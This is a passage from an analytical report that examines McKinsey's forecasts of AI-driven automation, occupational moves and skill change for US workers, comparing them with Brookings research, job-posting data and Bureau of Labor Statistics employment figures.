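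This last result complicates McKinsey's method, which counts skill overlap in a pathway's favor, because the jobs that require the fewest new skills are often worse than the one the worker lost. McKinsey grades pay separately to guard against this, but it probably compares the typical pay of the two occupations, not the worker's own pay before and after the move. Suppose billing clerks and medical secretaries both typically earn $44,000, but a clerk with 20 years of experience earns $52,000. Comparing typical pay would show no loss if the clerk became a medical secretary. If the hospital starts new secretaries at $44,000, the clerk takes a 15 percent pay cut.

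The layoff studies probably overstate the losses of the average worker who changes occupations. They follow people who lost their jobs suddenly after years at one employer. The 11 million also include people who will leave a shrinking occupation by choice, and young people with little seniority to lose. Earlier displaced workers often looked for work when jobs were scarce, whereas McKinsey expects a shortage of workers. Still, displaced workers lost more than a year's pay even in good times, which is enough reason to doubt that "direct" moves will be painless for people in mid-career.

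### Who could cope with losing a job to AI?

Manning and Aguirre developed a measure of adaptive capacity, meaning a worker's ability to get through a job loss and find new work. It accounts for savings, skills, location and age. Heck and colleagues, at the Brookings Institution and the nonprofit Opportunity@Work, applied it to the more than 70 million American workers who have skills but no four-year degree.

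They combined it with a measure of AI exposure from Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. This measure estimates the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or help with, based on the abilities of AI models and records of how people use Claude. Heck and colleagues call an occupation highly exposed if it ranks in the top quarter. About 15.6 million workers without a degree are in highly exposed occupations, and 3.5 million of them also have low adaptive capacity.

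Those 3.5 million make up 67 percent of all workers who are both highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt, which implies a total of about 5.2 million. By the same arithmetic, highly exposed occupations employ about 36 million people, so only about one in seven of those workers has low adaptive capacity. This is much more optimistic than McKinsey's forecast, in which almost half of transitioning workers face an unpaved pathway.

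However, the exposed workers are a different group from McKinsey's 11 million. They include accountants and financial managers, who tend to have savings and may never need to change occupations. McKinsey's 11 million are people in shrinking occupations, including packagers and dishwashers, whose work robots may take over. A measure of language-model use mostly misses these workers. Workers can also count as exposed when AI would help them rather than replace them. The 5.2 million is best read as a rough count of office and service workers who would be in trouble if they did lose their jobs to AI.

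The Brookings study also identifies a problem that grading a single move misses. Heck and colleagues sort occupations into three kinds by their place in a career. "Origin" jobs are accessible starting points, "Gateway" jobs pay better and teach skills that help workers advance further, and "Destination" jobs are the higher-paid jobs where these careers often end. A cashier or receptionist, for example, can become a customer service representative, and later a sales representative or human resources assistant.

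Nearly 11 million workers without a degree are in highly exposed Gateway occupations, many of them clerical. (The match with McKinsey's 11 million is a coincidence.) Almost half of the pathways from Gateway to Destination jobs are also highly exposed. If companies stopped hiring customer service representatives, receptionists would lose a possible promotion, and a forecast of receptionist jobs would not show that loss. Employers would also lose a source of experienced sales staff, because people who answered customers' calls used to move into those jobs.

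Exposure also varies by city. In Palm Bay, Florida, 35.5 percent of workers in Gateway jobs who don't have a degree are highly exposed, compared with about 24 percent in Milwaukee. If many clerks in one city lose their jobs in the same year, they will compete for the same few openings nearby.

AI could also make some moves easier. Heck and colleagues suggest it could speed up learning and give useful feedback, letting people without a degree do work that now requires more knowledge. A new project manager with a good AI assistant may need to know much less about forecasting methods than one hired in 2020. The skill gaps McKinsey describes could then be smaller in 2035 than today's job requirements imply, though employers might also need fewer project managers.

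### Does skill overlap predict real moves?

Ramírez and colleagues say they classify the skills they compare using Lightcast, a company that analyzes job postings, and ESCO, the European Union's catalog of skills and occupations.

There is good evidence that workers tend to move to occupations with similar tasks. *How General Is Human Capital?* (Gathmann and Schönberg, 2010) followed German workers and found this pattern, especially as they gained experience. Heck and colleagues cite consistent findings that workers are more likely to move up into occupations that share skills with their current one. A packager is therefore a better candidate for fabrication than for bookkeeping, and a training agency can use skill overlap to draw up a first list of options.

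A count of skills is much less reliable for judging how hard a particular move is. It gives "checks vital signs" the same weight as "manages budgets", though the first takes days to learn and the second can take years. It also doesn't measure how well someone has to do each thing. Both an assistant and a project manager "manage stakeholders", but the assistant finds a time for the meeting, while the project manager may have to tell a client that a bridge will be a year late. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), a survey of more than 1,500 large employers around the world, found that growing jobs need higher proficiency as well as a wider range of skills than declining ones, according to Times of Oman's *Growing jobs demand broader skills as workplace transitions become harder* (2026).

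Job postings also introduce errors, because employers list what they want to emphasize rather than everything the job involves. McKinsey itself noted in 2025 that a skill can appear less often in postings and still be essential, for example when employers start to take it for granted.

McKinsey has also studied the job moves that people have actually made. Its *Understanding how American workers progress to higher-wage jobs* describes a research effort, begun in 2019, that mapped the routes people had taken out of low-wage and declining jobs. Markle's *Unlocking Job Progressions* (2022), from a project McKinsey took part in, drew on 29 million job histories.

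Such records show narrower choices for workers than a list of shared skills does. Brookings' *Moving Up* (2021) mapped workers' moves between occupations and used an algorithm to identify 15 groups of closely linked occupations. Workers often changed occupation within a group but rarely left it. For McKinsey's forecast to hold, many people would have to move between groups, from offices and shops into hospitals and building sites.

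Records of past moves have limits as well. Brookings' *Mobility pathways* (2020) uses moves between 2003 and 2019 from a federal household survey. It includes only people who changed occupations without a spell of unemployment, which leaves out many who had been laid off. The survey data also lacked individual wages, so the study used the typical pay for each person's occupation. And past moves reflect past hiring rules. If employers have always required project managers to have a degree, few assistants will have become project managers, however well they could have done the job.

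Skill overlap is therefore a little like technical automation potential. It suggests which moves could work if employers, schools and licensing boards allowed them, while job histories show which moves people manage under present conditions. McKinsey's 14 percent falls between the two because it also takes account of pay and credentials. It is probably too optimistic for an established worker who suddenly loses a job, since it leaves out distance, competition for the same openings and the pay that comes with seniority. A better test would grade pathways using job postings from 2015, then check which pathways displaced workers took over the next ten years and what they earned.

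## What would change for workers who stay in their occupation?

Most American workers would keep their occupation but spend part of the week on new tasks. Ramírez and colleagues project that more than 70 percent of workers could need some reinvention, meaning new tasks may take up more than 15 percent of their time. That is about 110 million of the country's 157 million employees. Even if this group includes all 11 million workers who would change occupations, roughly 100 million would face this change while staying in theirs.

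McKinsey expects jobs to be reinvented in growing occupations as well as shrinking ones. Radiology is an early example. According to McKinsey, the number of radiologists grew by about 3 percent a year from 2017 to 2024, while AI took on more of the image analysis. The Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, has enlarged its radiology staff by more than half since 2016 and now uses hundreds of AI models.

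### The 15 percent threshold

The 70 percent figure is the share of workers who would have at least six hours of new tasks in a 40-hour week. A billing clerk with five hours of new tasks would not be counted, and one with seven would count the same as one with 30, so the figure doesn't show how much the work would change for most of the people it includes.

A higher threshold would produce a lower figure, and how much lower depends on how evenly the new tasks are spread across workers. The table compares two imaginary economies that both match McKinsey's 70 percent. In the "wide" economy, new tasks take between 0 and 50 percent of a worker's time, with workers distributed evenly over that range. In the "narrow" economy, the range is only 12 to 22 percent.

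| Threshold for reinvention | Workers above it, wide economy | Workers above it, narrow economy |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of time | 70% | 70% |
| 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 25% | 50% | 0% |
| 30% | 40% | 0% |

The economy as a whole is probably closer to McKinsey's forecast, because automation would affect some occupations much more than others. Freed time would also make up more than two-fifths of the hours people still work, which leaves plenty of room for new tasks. But workers would spend some of that time doing more of their old work, as when a nurse sees more patients, and this would not count as reinvention.

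The result also depends on what counts as a new task. A clerk who used to write letters and now corrects drafts written by software could be counted as doing a new task or as doing the old one in a different way.

Jobs also changed before AI. In 2025 McKinsey found that job postings for the average occupation listed 64 distinct skills, up from 54 a decade earlier. At least ten of the 64, or 16 percent, were additions. That percentage measures skills rather than hours, and some of the increase comes from employers describing jobs in more detail. Still, for a worker just above the 15 percent threshold, the amount of change may be fairly ordinary for a decade.

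Employers expect change on a similar scale. *Changing jobs are making reskilling a business priority* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a 2025 World Economic Forum survey of more than 1,000 large employers in 55 economies. They expected 59 of every 100 workers to need training by 2030, including 19 who could then move to a different role in the same organization.

### Three kinds of skill

Ramírez and colleagues divide useful skills into three kinds. "Essential" skills widen a worker's choice of careers, "enabling" skills lead to better-paid jobs, and "empowering" skills prepare people for continuous change. The skills they report as growing in demand, such as AI fluency and adaptability, are empowering. The examples below of essential and enabling skills come from McKinsey's 2025 report, which did not use these labels.

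| Kind of skill | Likely examples | Use to a billing clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | Communication, problem solving, customer relations | Applying for other office jobs |
| Enabling | Management, data analysis | Becoming the office manager |
| Empowering | AI fluency, adaptability, curiosity | Learning to supervise new billing software |

The 2025 report identified eight skills that employers in most occupations ask for: communication, management, operations, problem solving, leadership, attention to detail, customer relations and writing. Each was relevant in at least 76 percent of occupations. These skills are useful for getting many kinds of jobs, but they give an applicant little advantage because most other applicants have them too.

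The link between enabling skills and pay is also weaker than the name implies. Higher-paid jobs emphasize management, information and digital skills more, but that doesn't mean a clerk who takes a budgeting course will get a raise. The company may have only one manager's job, and it may want someone with experience or a degree for the role. Some skills also fit more than one category. Leadership, for example, is both widely requested and typical of well-paid work.

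### What the job postings show

Ramírez and colleagues report that demand for AI fluency, the ability to use and manage AI tools, has grown elevenfold since 2022. Demand has grown fivefold for adaptability and threefold for resilience, curiosity and willingness to learn.

Demand for a skill can grow this quickly while the skill remains rare in job postings. If three in every 1,000 postings listed AI fluency in 2022, an elevenfold increase would bring the number to 33. If the number listing communication skills rose from 400 to 440 per 1,000, that would be an increase of only 10 percent, but it would add 40 postings, compared with 30 for AI fluency.

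The Irish Times' *Irish job ads requiring AI-related skills jumped 60% last year, PwC says* (2026) reports that 2.3 percent of Irish job postings mentioned AI skills in 2024. If the total number of postings stayed the same, the 60 percent rise would bring that share to about 3.7 percent.

McKinsey's earlier figure for AI fluency, a nearly sevenfold rise in two years, is based on the number of people employed in occupations where at least 5 percent of job postings list such a skill. That number rose from about 1 million in 2023 to 7 million in 2025. If the share of postings listing one goes from 4.9 to 5.1 percent in an occupation with a million workers, the total jumps by a million, even though about 95 percent of the occupation's postings still don't ask for AI fluency. If the elevenfold figure uses the same method, it may exaggerate the change too.

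In 2025, three-quarters of the demand for AI skills was in computing and mathematics, management, and business and finance. There was very little demand in nine occupational groups, including construction, transportation and food service, that together make up about 40 percent of the workforce.

Much of the increase for adaptability and curiosity may reflect a change in what employers write in job ads rather than in what they want. In the World Economic Forum's *Skills outlook*, 67 percent of employers worldwide call resilience, flexibility and agility a core skill, and half say the same of curiosity and lifelong learning. Employers are unlikely to have cared only a fifth as much about adaptability in 2022. The World Economic Forum's *New economy skills* (2025) found that only 72 percent of US postings name at least one "human-centric" skill, and only 44 percent in supply chain and transport,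 because employers often take these skills for granted. Some employers may have started to list them, and AI software that drafts job ads could be adding the same words by default.

The growth in mentions of AI fluency is better evidence of a real change, because few employers in 2022 could have assumed that applicants knew how to use tools that had barely reached the market. Postings also help show which fields change first. McKinsey found that nearly 600 new skills appeared in postings in two years, about a third of all those added in a decade. That is about twice the yearly rate of the previous eight years. Mentions of writing, research and simple mathematics fell, although many jobs still require these skills.

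Job postings are only indirect evidence of how work changes for people who keep their jobs, because they show whom employers hope to hire. A water company can give its current clerks new software without advertising anything.

### The Skill Change Index

In November 2025 McKinsey introduced the Skill Change Index, which estimates how much of the work that uses a given skill employers will have automated by 2030. It uses expected adoption, not just technical potential. In simplified form,

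index = (t₁a₁ + t₂a₂ + … + tₙaₙ) ÷ (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ)

Each t is the time people spend on an activity that uses the skill, and each a is the share of that activity that employers will have automated. So an activity that takes 20 hours a week counts ten times as much as one that takes two.

To calculate the index, McKinsey identified the skills each activity uses. It took about 7,000 skills from job postings and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to match them to the activities of each occupation. This produced about 3.4 million combinations. The analysts prepared 1,000 examples by hand and spot-checked the results.

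The next table applies the index to one billing clerk, using invented hours and adoption rates.

| Activity | Hours a week | Automated by 2030 | Skills used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing standard bills | 20 | 50% | Invoicing |
| Answering routine questions | 10 | 40% | Customer relations |
| Settling disputed bills | 10 | 10% | Invoicing, customer relations, conflict resolution |

The clerk uses invoicing for 30 hours a week, and software takes over 11 of those hours, so invoicing scores 37 percent. Customer relations scores 25 percent and conflict resolution 10 percent. McKinsey calculates these scores for every occupation and combines them, giving more weight to occupations that employ more people.

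In McKinsey's midpoint scenario, a quarter of skills score below 23 percent and a quarter above 33 percent. Digital and information skills rank highest as a group. Individual skills near the top include invoicing, accounting processes and programming in specific languages. Assisting and caring skills rank lowest, along with interpersonal skills such as coaching and negotiation. Quality assurance scores in the middle, at 28 percent, but in the early scenario about half of the work that uses it would be automated.

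McKinsey expects demand to fall for many of the skills in the top quarter by exposure to automation. It expects skills in the middle to be used differently and those in the bottom quarter to endure. Learning the skills it calls enabling is therefore riskier than it seems, because the digital and information skills typical of well-paid jobs are also the most exposed. A clerk who spends a year learning a database language to earn more may find that software already writes the queries. Management skills look safer. Given AI's progress since 2025, the exposure scores for programming and data analysis are probably too low.

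Another weakness of the index is that it gives every skill used in an activity the same adoption rate, even if software does the arithmetic in a disputed bill and the clerk does all the talking. It also ranks skills against each other, so a quarter of them would count as highly exposed even if automation hardly spread. It is therefore unsurprising that McKinsey found at least one highly exposed skill in nearly every occupation, since the average occupation has 64 skills.

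McKinsey finds that about 72 percent of skills are useful both in work that AI could do and in work that people must do. It assigns a skill to people or to AI, rather than counting it as shared, once enough of the time spent using it falls on one side. The cutoff is 55 percent in McKinsey's description of its method but 80 percent in a note to its chart. The chart probably uses 80 percent, because a 55 percent cutoff would require 72 percent of skills to be split almost evenly, which is hard to believe. But with an 80 percent cutoff, a skill can count as shared even if nearly four-fifths of its use is in work that AI could do. People would still use such a skill, but far fewer might earn a living from it.

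### The billing manager's week

The manager of the water company's billing office would keep the same job title in 2035. McKinsey expects AI mostly to augment management. Its 2025 report describes a possible division of work in which software sets schedules, tracks spending and looks for patterns in staff performance, while managers settle the conflicts it flags, adjust priorities and coach their teams. Estrada lists new duties from the 2026 report, including checking AI-generated work, making sure people use AI responsibly and redesigning workflows.

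The hours here are again illustrative.

| Work | Hours in 2026 | Hours in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedules, reports and budget tracking | 16 | 4 |
| Meetings with other departments | 10 | 10 |
| Hiring and coaching clerks | 8 | 11 |
| Difficult complaints | 6 | 8 |
| Checking the software's work | 0 | 4 |
| Redesigning workflows and setting rules for AI | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 40 |

The manager hands over 12 hours of work a week and spends seven of those hours on new tasks. That is 17.5 percent of the week, which is above McKinsey's threshold but would be below a threshold of 20 percent. The other five hours go to coaching and complaints, which are old tasks. If two of the coaching hours are spent teaching clerks to use the software, and McKinsey counts that as a new task, the share of time on new tasks rises to 22.5 percent.

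Checking could take far more or far less time than this. McKinsey describes a large utility that receives more than seven million support calls a year. AI agents handle about 40 percent of them and resolve over 80 percent of those without a person, which comes to at least 2.2 million calls. Reviewing each of these for three minutes would take about 112,000 hours a year, the work of about 56 full-time employees. Reviewing one in a hundred would take about half of one employee's time. A company can rely on a sample when mistakes are easy to correct, but it may need to check every decision to disconnect a customer's water.

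At the utility, the cost per call fell by about half and customer satisfaction rose by six percentage points. The remaining staff now deal with more complex and emotional calls. In another of McKinsey's cases, sales staff at a technology company saved 30 to 50 percent of their time and used some of it to write proposals and negotiate. These are examples of successful projects, so they don't show what the average company will do with freed time.

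The new mix of work could be more interesting for the clerks but more tiring. McKinsey's *The human skills at a premium in the age of AI* (2026) acknowledges that the work left after AI takes over routine tasks can be more mentally demanding. A clerk who used to handle 40 easy questions and five angry callers a day might now handle 20 angry callers.

Harder work may bring better pay. *AI is rapidly reshaping the skills employers want most from workers* (Hale, 2026) describes PwC research that found that jobs and wages grew faster where AI automates part of the workflow. But companies may have introduced AI first in fields that were already growing and paying well, so clerks can't count on the same result.

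They would also need time for training. PwC's *Companies risk losing their most AI-savvy employees while leaving majority behind* (2026) reports that workers' access to training is falling even as they use AI more and their workplaces change faster. If the water company leaves its clerks to learn the new software between calls, they may miss errors that a few days of training could have taught them to catch.

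## How have McKinsey's forecasts changed since 2017, and how have they held up?

Since December 2017, McKinsey has more than doubled the share of US work hours that it expects employers to automate, yet it now expects only about half as many workers to move to a different occupational group. The two forecasts moved in opposite directions mostly because McKinsey changed how it converts automated hours into lost jobs.

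McKinsey began the series in January 2017 with *A future that works* and published *Jobs lost, jobs gained* that December. *The future of work in America* (2019) compared cities and counties. According to McKinsey text reprinted by the trade site EMSNow, the 2019 report's national outlook drew on the earlier modeling, which projected more jobs in 2030 even after automation. *The future of work after COVID-19* (2021) added the effects of the pandemic, and the 2023 report added generative AI.

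| Published | Horizon | Measure | Share of US work hours | Workers who must change occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Present | Potential | 46% (about half worldwide) | No estimate |
| January 2017 | 2055 | Adoption, midpoint | About half, worldwide | No estimate |
| December 2017 | 2030 | Adoption, midpoint | 23% | 16 million to another group (54 million in the fastest scenario) |
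| July 2019 | 2030 | Adoption, midpoint | Earlier national modeling | No new national headline |
| February 2021 | 2030 | Adoption | No new headline | About 16 million (implied) |
| July 2023 | 2030 | Adoption, midpoint | 29.5% | 11.8 million, 9 million of them to another group |
| May 2024 | 2030 | Adoption, midpoint | Up to 30%, US and Europe | Almost 12 million |
| November 2025 | Present | Potential, late scenario | 57% | No estimate |
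| September 2026 | 2035 | Adoption, base case | About half | 11 million, 7.7 million of them to another group |

The figure for 2021, about 16 million moves, is inferred from the 2023 report. In that report, McKinsey counted 8.6 million moves from 2019 to 2022, forecast 11.8 million more by 2030, and called the total almost 25 percent higher than its previous estimate. *The upskilling imperative* gives a similar figure, roughly 10 percent of the workforce by 2030, and puts this about two percentage points higher than before the pandemic.

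### Half of all hours, 20 years sooner

The two figures from January 2017 are easy to confuse because both are about half. One was the share of work that existing technology could do, and the other was the share that employers might have automated by 2055. Xinhua's *Half of today's work activities could be automated by 2055* (2017) combined them, reporting that half of activities "have the potential to be automated" with current technology by 2055. The 2055 date applied only to adoption, which McKinsey said could come 20 years earlier or later.

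In the 2026 base case, American employers automate half of work hours by 2035, the earliest year in the 2017 range. Part of the difference is geographic, because the 2017 range was worldwide and high wages make machines worth buying sooner in the United States than in most countries. In December 2017, McKinsey's midpoint forecast for 2030 was that 23 percent of hours would be automated in the United States and about 15 percent worldwide. McKinsey also brought its worldwide forecast forward in June 2023, when it took account of generative AI and moved its midpoint for automating half of all activities from 2055 to about 2045.

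That revision corrected a clear mistake about technology. McKinsey had expected software to understand language as well as the median person in about 2028 at the earliest, but in 2023 it wrote that AI was already reaching that level. Its midpoint estimate of the share of US work hours that could technically be automated rose from 44 to 62 percent, and the share it projected would actually be automated by 2030 rose from 21.5 to 29.5 percent.

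Both adoption figures came from the same model with the same horizon, so the eight-point increase reflects new technology rather than new definitions. But the increase is an average of two very different scenarios, early and late adoption. McKinsey published the figures for each scenario with generative AI and roughly how much generative AI changed them, and the rest of this table is derived from those numbers.

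| Share of US hours automated by 2030 | Late scenario | Midpoint | Early scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without generative AI | About 3% | 21.5% | About 40% |
| With generative AI | 3.7% | 29.5% | 55.3% |

Generative AI added 15 percentage points to the early scenario but only one to the late scenario, in which employers automate very little by 2030 even with it. A reader who saw "30 percent by 2030" could easily have missed that McKinsey's range ran from almost nothing to more than half.

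The largest increases were in fields that earlier automation had barely affected. According to McKinsey, adoption rose by 14 to 16 points in science and technology, education, the arts, and business and law. McKinsey still expected employment in all four to keep growing.

McKinsey's estimates of automation potential stopped rising after 2023. The midpoint was 62 percent in 2023 and 61 percent in 2025, when the late scenario gave 57 percent and the early one 65 percent. AI improved greatly between the two estimates, but much of the improvement was in completing long tasks reliably with little supervision. McKinsey's method rates separate capabilities, such as understanding language or planning, so it probably misses most of that improvement. The flat estimate therefore suggests a limit in the method more than a pause in the technology.

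The forecasts for 2030 barely changed either. McKinsey repeated "up to 30 percent" in 2024, and the dollar figures in its 2025 report imply about 27 percent. McKinsey's *Skills reset for the AI age* gives a midpoint forecast of roughly a quarter to a third of hours within five years, and up to 60 percent for the most affected skills if adoption is faster.

McKinsey's forecast rose to about half of US work hours only in the 2026 report, which also moved the horizon from 2030 to 2035. How much of the increase comes from the five extra years depends on how the 2023 scenarios would have continued after 2030.

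| | Early scenario in 2035 | Late scenario in 2035 | Midpoint in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower continuation | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Faster continuation | 80% | 15% | 47.5% |

On these assumptions, the later date alone would raise the 2023 forecast by 10 to 18 percentage points. The full increase is about 25 points if "more than half" means 55 percent, so the other 7 to 15 points would have to come from higher ratings of the technology, faster assumed adoption, or a base case closer to the early scenario than the old midpoint was. Higher ratings are the most likely source, given how much AI improved in 2026. Only the first two would mean that McKinsey had changed its view of automation.

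In May 2026 a McKinsey partner said that up to half of work hours could change within five years. "Up to" suggests the fast end of a range, and hours can change without being automated, so the remark is not necessarily the September forecast moved up by four years. It is close to the early scenario of 2023, which already had employers automating 55 percent of hours by 2030.

### More automation, fewer moves

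Gioino points out that the 11 million workers in the new forecast are close to the 12 million in the 2023 one. The similarity is odd because the new forecast has nearly twice as much automation and two more years for it to happen.

*Jobs lost, jobs gained* forecast that automating 23 percent of US work hours by 2030 would remove the equivalent of 39 million jobs, about 23 percent of the workforce. McKinsey assumed that employers would no longer need workers for any of the automated hours. In the 2026 base case, employers no longer need workers for only a little under two-fifths of them. The table compares the three forecasts, and "group" in it means a broad family of occupations in each report.

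| | December 2017 | July 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hours automated | 23% | 29.5% | About 55% |
| Share of those hours displaced | All | Probably all | About 38% |
| Jobs removed | 39 million | About 46 million (implied) | 36 million |
| Years covered | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Moves to another group, per year | 1.1 million | 1.1 million | 770,000 |

The 2023 column assumes that McKinsey's forecast of labor demand treated automation as a substitute for labor, as its productivity calculation did. McKinsey also wrote that the 2023 report's basic method and assumptions were consistent with those of its earlier reports. If the assumption is right, automation removes about 46 million jobs in the 2023 model, ten million more than in the new one. Fewer people have to move to other work in the new model because it removes fewer jobs, even though machines do far more of the work.

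In McKinsey's fastest 2017 scenario, automation would eliminate 73 million jobs by 2030, and up to 54 million Americans, a third of the workforce, would move to another occupational group. In the 2026 base case, automation would take over a larger share of work hours, but only 7 percent of workers would move.

The new conversion is more realistic in principle. The old method, for example, could reproduce the growing number of radiologists only by assuming a large rise in demand for scans. But the displaced share has no track record, and McKinsey introduced it in the same edition that steeply raised its adoption forecast. The headline figure therefore barely changed, from 12 million then to 11 million now, partly because two large changes happened to nearly cancel out.

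Smaller changes also affect the comparison. Each forecast starts from employment at the time, so a clerical job that disappeared in 2024 counted toward the 2023 forecast but cannot count toward the 2026 one. The 2026 report also uses 22 occupational groups, up from 17 in the 2023 report, which should increase the number of moves counted between groups. The annual number has nevertheless fallen by about a third, so the new groups probably don't explain the decline.

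Retirement is harder to compare. For 2019 to 2022, McKinsey subtracted estimated retirements from the jobs lost in each occupation, dividing the national total in proportion to the number of workers aged 65 and over. Its definition of future moves mentions only net declines in employment. If McKinsey didn't subtract retirements from the 11.8 million future moves, that figure was too high to compare with the 8.6 million past moves, and a forecast that subtracted them would be lower even if the labor market hadn't changed.

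The 2023 report also forecast that production work, such as factory assembly, would shrink by 1 percent, or about 130,000 jobs, but that 1.4 million production workers would need to change occupations. The net loss is much smaller because growth in some factory jobs offsets declines in others, though that growth does not help people whose own occupation is shrinking.

McKinsey now forecasts fewer moves but describes them more dramatically. Its 2024 report described almost 12 million moves as in line with the pre-pandemic norm. Ramírez and colleagues write that the change may require "the largest and most sustained workforce transformation in US history". The stronger wording is based on moves between fields, which Catlin puts at 3.6 times the historical rate. Under the 2023 forecast, however, 1.1 million workers a year would have moved between groups, more than under the new one, so the claim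 reflects a different benchmark more than a larger expected upheaval.

### Has the burden shifted toward better-paid workers?

In the 2023 forecast, low-paid workers were up to 14 times as likely as the best-paid to need a new occupation. The 2026 figure is 7.6 times, but it probably compares them with the top two wage quintiles, while the 2023 figure used only the top one.

The ratio of 14 applied to the second-lowest quintile, people earning $30,800 to $38,200 a year, while the ratio for the lowest quintile was about 10. McKinsey explained that replacing the lowest-paid labor may not save money, and that some of these jobs involve unpredictable physical work or contact with customers.

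The 2023 figures allow a rough conversion. Of the 11.8 million moves, 9.4 million were in the bottom two quintiles. If quintiles are equal in size and the two ratios are 14.3 and 10, the top quintile had

9.4 million ÷ (14.3 + 10) ≈ 0.4 million

moves. That leaves about 2 million for the middle quintile and the second-highest. If the second-highest had between a third and a half of these, the top two quintiles together had between 1.1 and 1.4 million, and the bottom two had about seven to nine times as many. The new ratio of 7.6 is in the middle of that range, so the apparent halving of the gap is probably a change of definition.

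However, the share of moves made by workers in the bottom two pay quintiles appears to have fallen slightly, from almost 80 percent in the 2023 forecast to roughly 71 percent in the new one, if both use the same definitions. Middle-paid workers would make up most of the difference.

### What happened to employment before 2023

McKinsey forecasts demand for labor, which can differ from the number of people in work that official statistics count. Between 2019 and 2022, the number of health aides, technicians and wellness workers fell by 1 percent, although McKinsey had forecast growth in every edition. McKinsey attributed the fall to a lack of workers, many of whom had burned out or left for better pay, rather than a lack of demand. That explanation is convincing for nursing homes during a pandemic, but it also means that falling employment alone cannot refute a forecast of rising demand.

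The same report gives employment changes for all 17 groups, calculated from federal data. These changes provide a first test of the forecasts made before the pandemic.

| Occupational group in the 2023 report | Change in employment, 2019–22 |
|---|---|
| Managers | +20% |
| Business and legal professionals | +8% |
| Science and technology professionals | +7% |
| Health professionals | +4% |
| Transportation services | +4% |
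| Office support | −1% |
| Builders | −2% |
| Education and workforce training | −3% |
| Food services | −6% |
| Customer service and sales | −8% |

Broadly as McKinsey forecast, professional and managerial work grew while office support and sales shrank. McKinsey concluded that the changes it had predicted were happening faster than expected. But the largest declines were in restaurants and shops that the pandemic had closed or emptied, and automation played little part in those declines. Office support, where McKinsey expected automation to have the most effect, fell by only 1 percent in three years. The period is therefore weak evidence that McKinsey identified the causes correctly.

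### How the 2023 forecasts are doing

In its 2023 report, McKinsey treated much of the pandemic's damage as permanent. It placed food services among the "hit and declining" occupations and forecast that food services would lose another 2 percent of its jobs by 2030. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational survey covers the first two years of the forecast period.

| Occupation | McKinsey's forecast for 2022–30 | Jobs, May 2022 | Jobs, May 2024 |
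|---|---|---|---|
| Home health and personal care aides | Among the largest gains | 3.5 million | 4.0 million |
| Registered nurses | Among the largest gains | 3.1 million | 3.3 million |
| Customer service representatives | Decline | 2.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Retail salespersons | 830,000 fewer jobs | 3.6 million | 3.8 million |
| Fast food and counter workers | Decline in food services as a whole | 3.3 million | 3.8 million |

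The health care forecasts were right. Employers found the aides they had lacked in 2022, and the number of aides grew by about 14 percent in two years. McKinsey was also right about customer service representatives, who mostly answer routine questions that software now handles.

It was wrong about food service, at least so far. People went back to restaurants, and restaurants hired again. McKinsey had mistaken a temporary fall for a trend, and Ramírez and colleagues no longer name food service among the main sources of decline. The forecast for retail salespersons also looked wrong in 2024. But later federal data, which Levanon analyzed, show sales jobs falling sharply, so McKinsey may have been early rather than mistaken. (The Bureau pools three years of survey responses for each estimate, which makes changes over two years imprecise.)

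McKinsey expected office support employment to fall 18 percent by 2030, a loss of 3.7 million jobs. The direction is right, since clerical employment has been falling, as Levanon also found. But an 18 percent fall in eight years is about 2.5 percent a year, and the number of secretaries and administrative assistants had already been shrinking at that rate for two decades. McKinsey in effect extended that decline to all office support, which did not require much foresight. The forecast will deserve more credit if other office support jobs, such as bookkeeping clerks and receptionists, decline as fast.

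Construction is on course to meet McKinsey's forecast of 12 percent more jobs by 2030. Industry employment rose roughly 6 percent between 2022 and 2025, from about 7.7 million to about 8.2 million. McKinsey's forecast emphasized federal spending on infrastructure and clean energy, but part of the growth has come from AI companies building data centers. McKinsey could not have known how many they would build.

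The 2023 forecast assumed that the US would pursue net-zero emissions by 2050, which would create 4.2 million jobs and displace 3.5 million by 2030. That assumption failed in 2025, when President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement in January and Congress cut clean-energy tax credits in July. Many of the expected new jobs will come later or not at all. Losses in oil, gas and car manufacturing will also be smaller than expected, so the effect on total employment is modest, but the forecast for particular occupations and places will be less accurate.

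McKinsey has forecast that transportation will grow by 2030 because of online shopping, and that it will decline by 2035. Both forecasts could come true if deliveries keep increasing until self-driving vehicles spread in the 2030s. Even then, the growth forecast would have been a poor reason to become a truck driver, since a 30-year-old driver needs work well beyond 2030.

It is too soon to judge McKinsey's forecast for science and technology jobs, but it is the most likely of the company's growth forecasts to fail. McKinsey expected 23 percent more of these jobs by 2030, with software developers among the largest gains, even though it also expected generative AI to take over much more of their work. Both can happen only if demand for software grows faster than AI reduces the labor needed to write it. AI has become much better at programming than McKinsey assumed in 2023, and the Bureau,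 which is usually cautious about AI, now expects it to have a mixed effect on computer occupations.

McKinsey's oldest prediction, that total employment would grow despite automation, has held. Employment grew by 10.9 percent in the decade to 2025. But employment grows in most decades, so a forecast made without considering automation would also have been correct. McKinsey also took its later job totals from the Bureau's projections, which assume full employment in the target year.

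### The share of hours is still untested

Nobody can yet check McKinsey's best-known figure, the share of work hours that automation could absorb, because no official survey counts the hours employers have automated and the target years of 2030 and 2035 have not arrived. Productivity, or output per hour of work, gives an indirect test.

In 2023 McKinsey expected all forms of automation together to help raise US productivity growth to 3 to 4 percent a year in the midpoint scenario, if companies and governments took significant action. The calculation is simple. Machines produce what people used to produce in the automated hours, and the people go on to produce something else. Automating 29.5 percent of hours then adds 29.5 percent to output in eight years:

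1.295^(1/8) ≈ 1.033

The forecast implies productivity growth of 3.3 percent a year. Actual growth averaged between 2 and 3 percent in 2023 and 2024. This shortfall doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because adoption follows an S-curve and most of the gain should come toward the end of the period.

By the same formula, automating 55 percent of hours in ten years would raise productivity by about 4.5 percent a year. The true figure could be lower, since workers may spend some of the saved time checking what the software produces, which adds nothing to output. But if employers are on track to automate half of all hours by 2035, productivity growth should rise well above its recent rate by the early 2030s.

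## Does the labor market so far fit the forecast?

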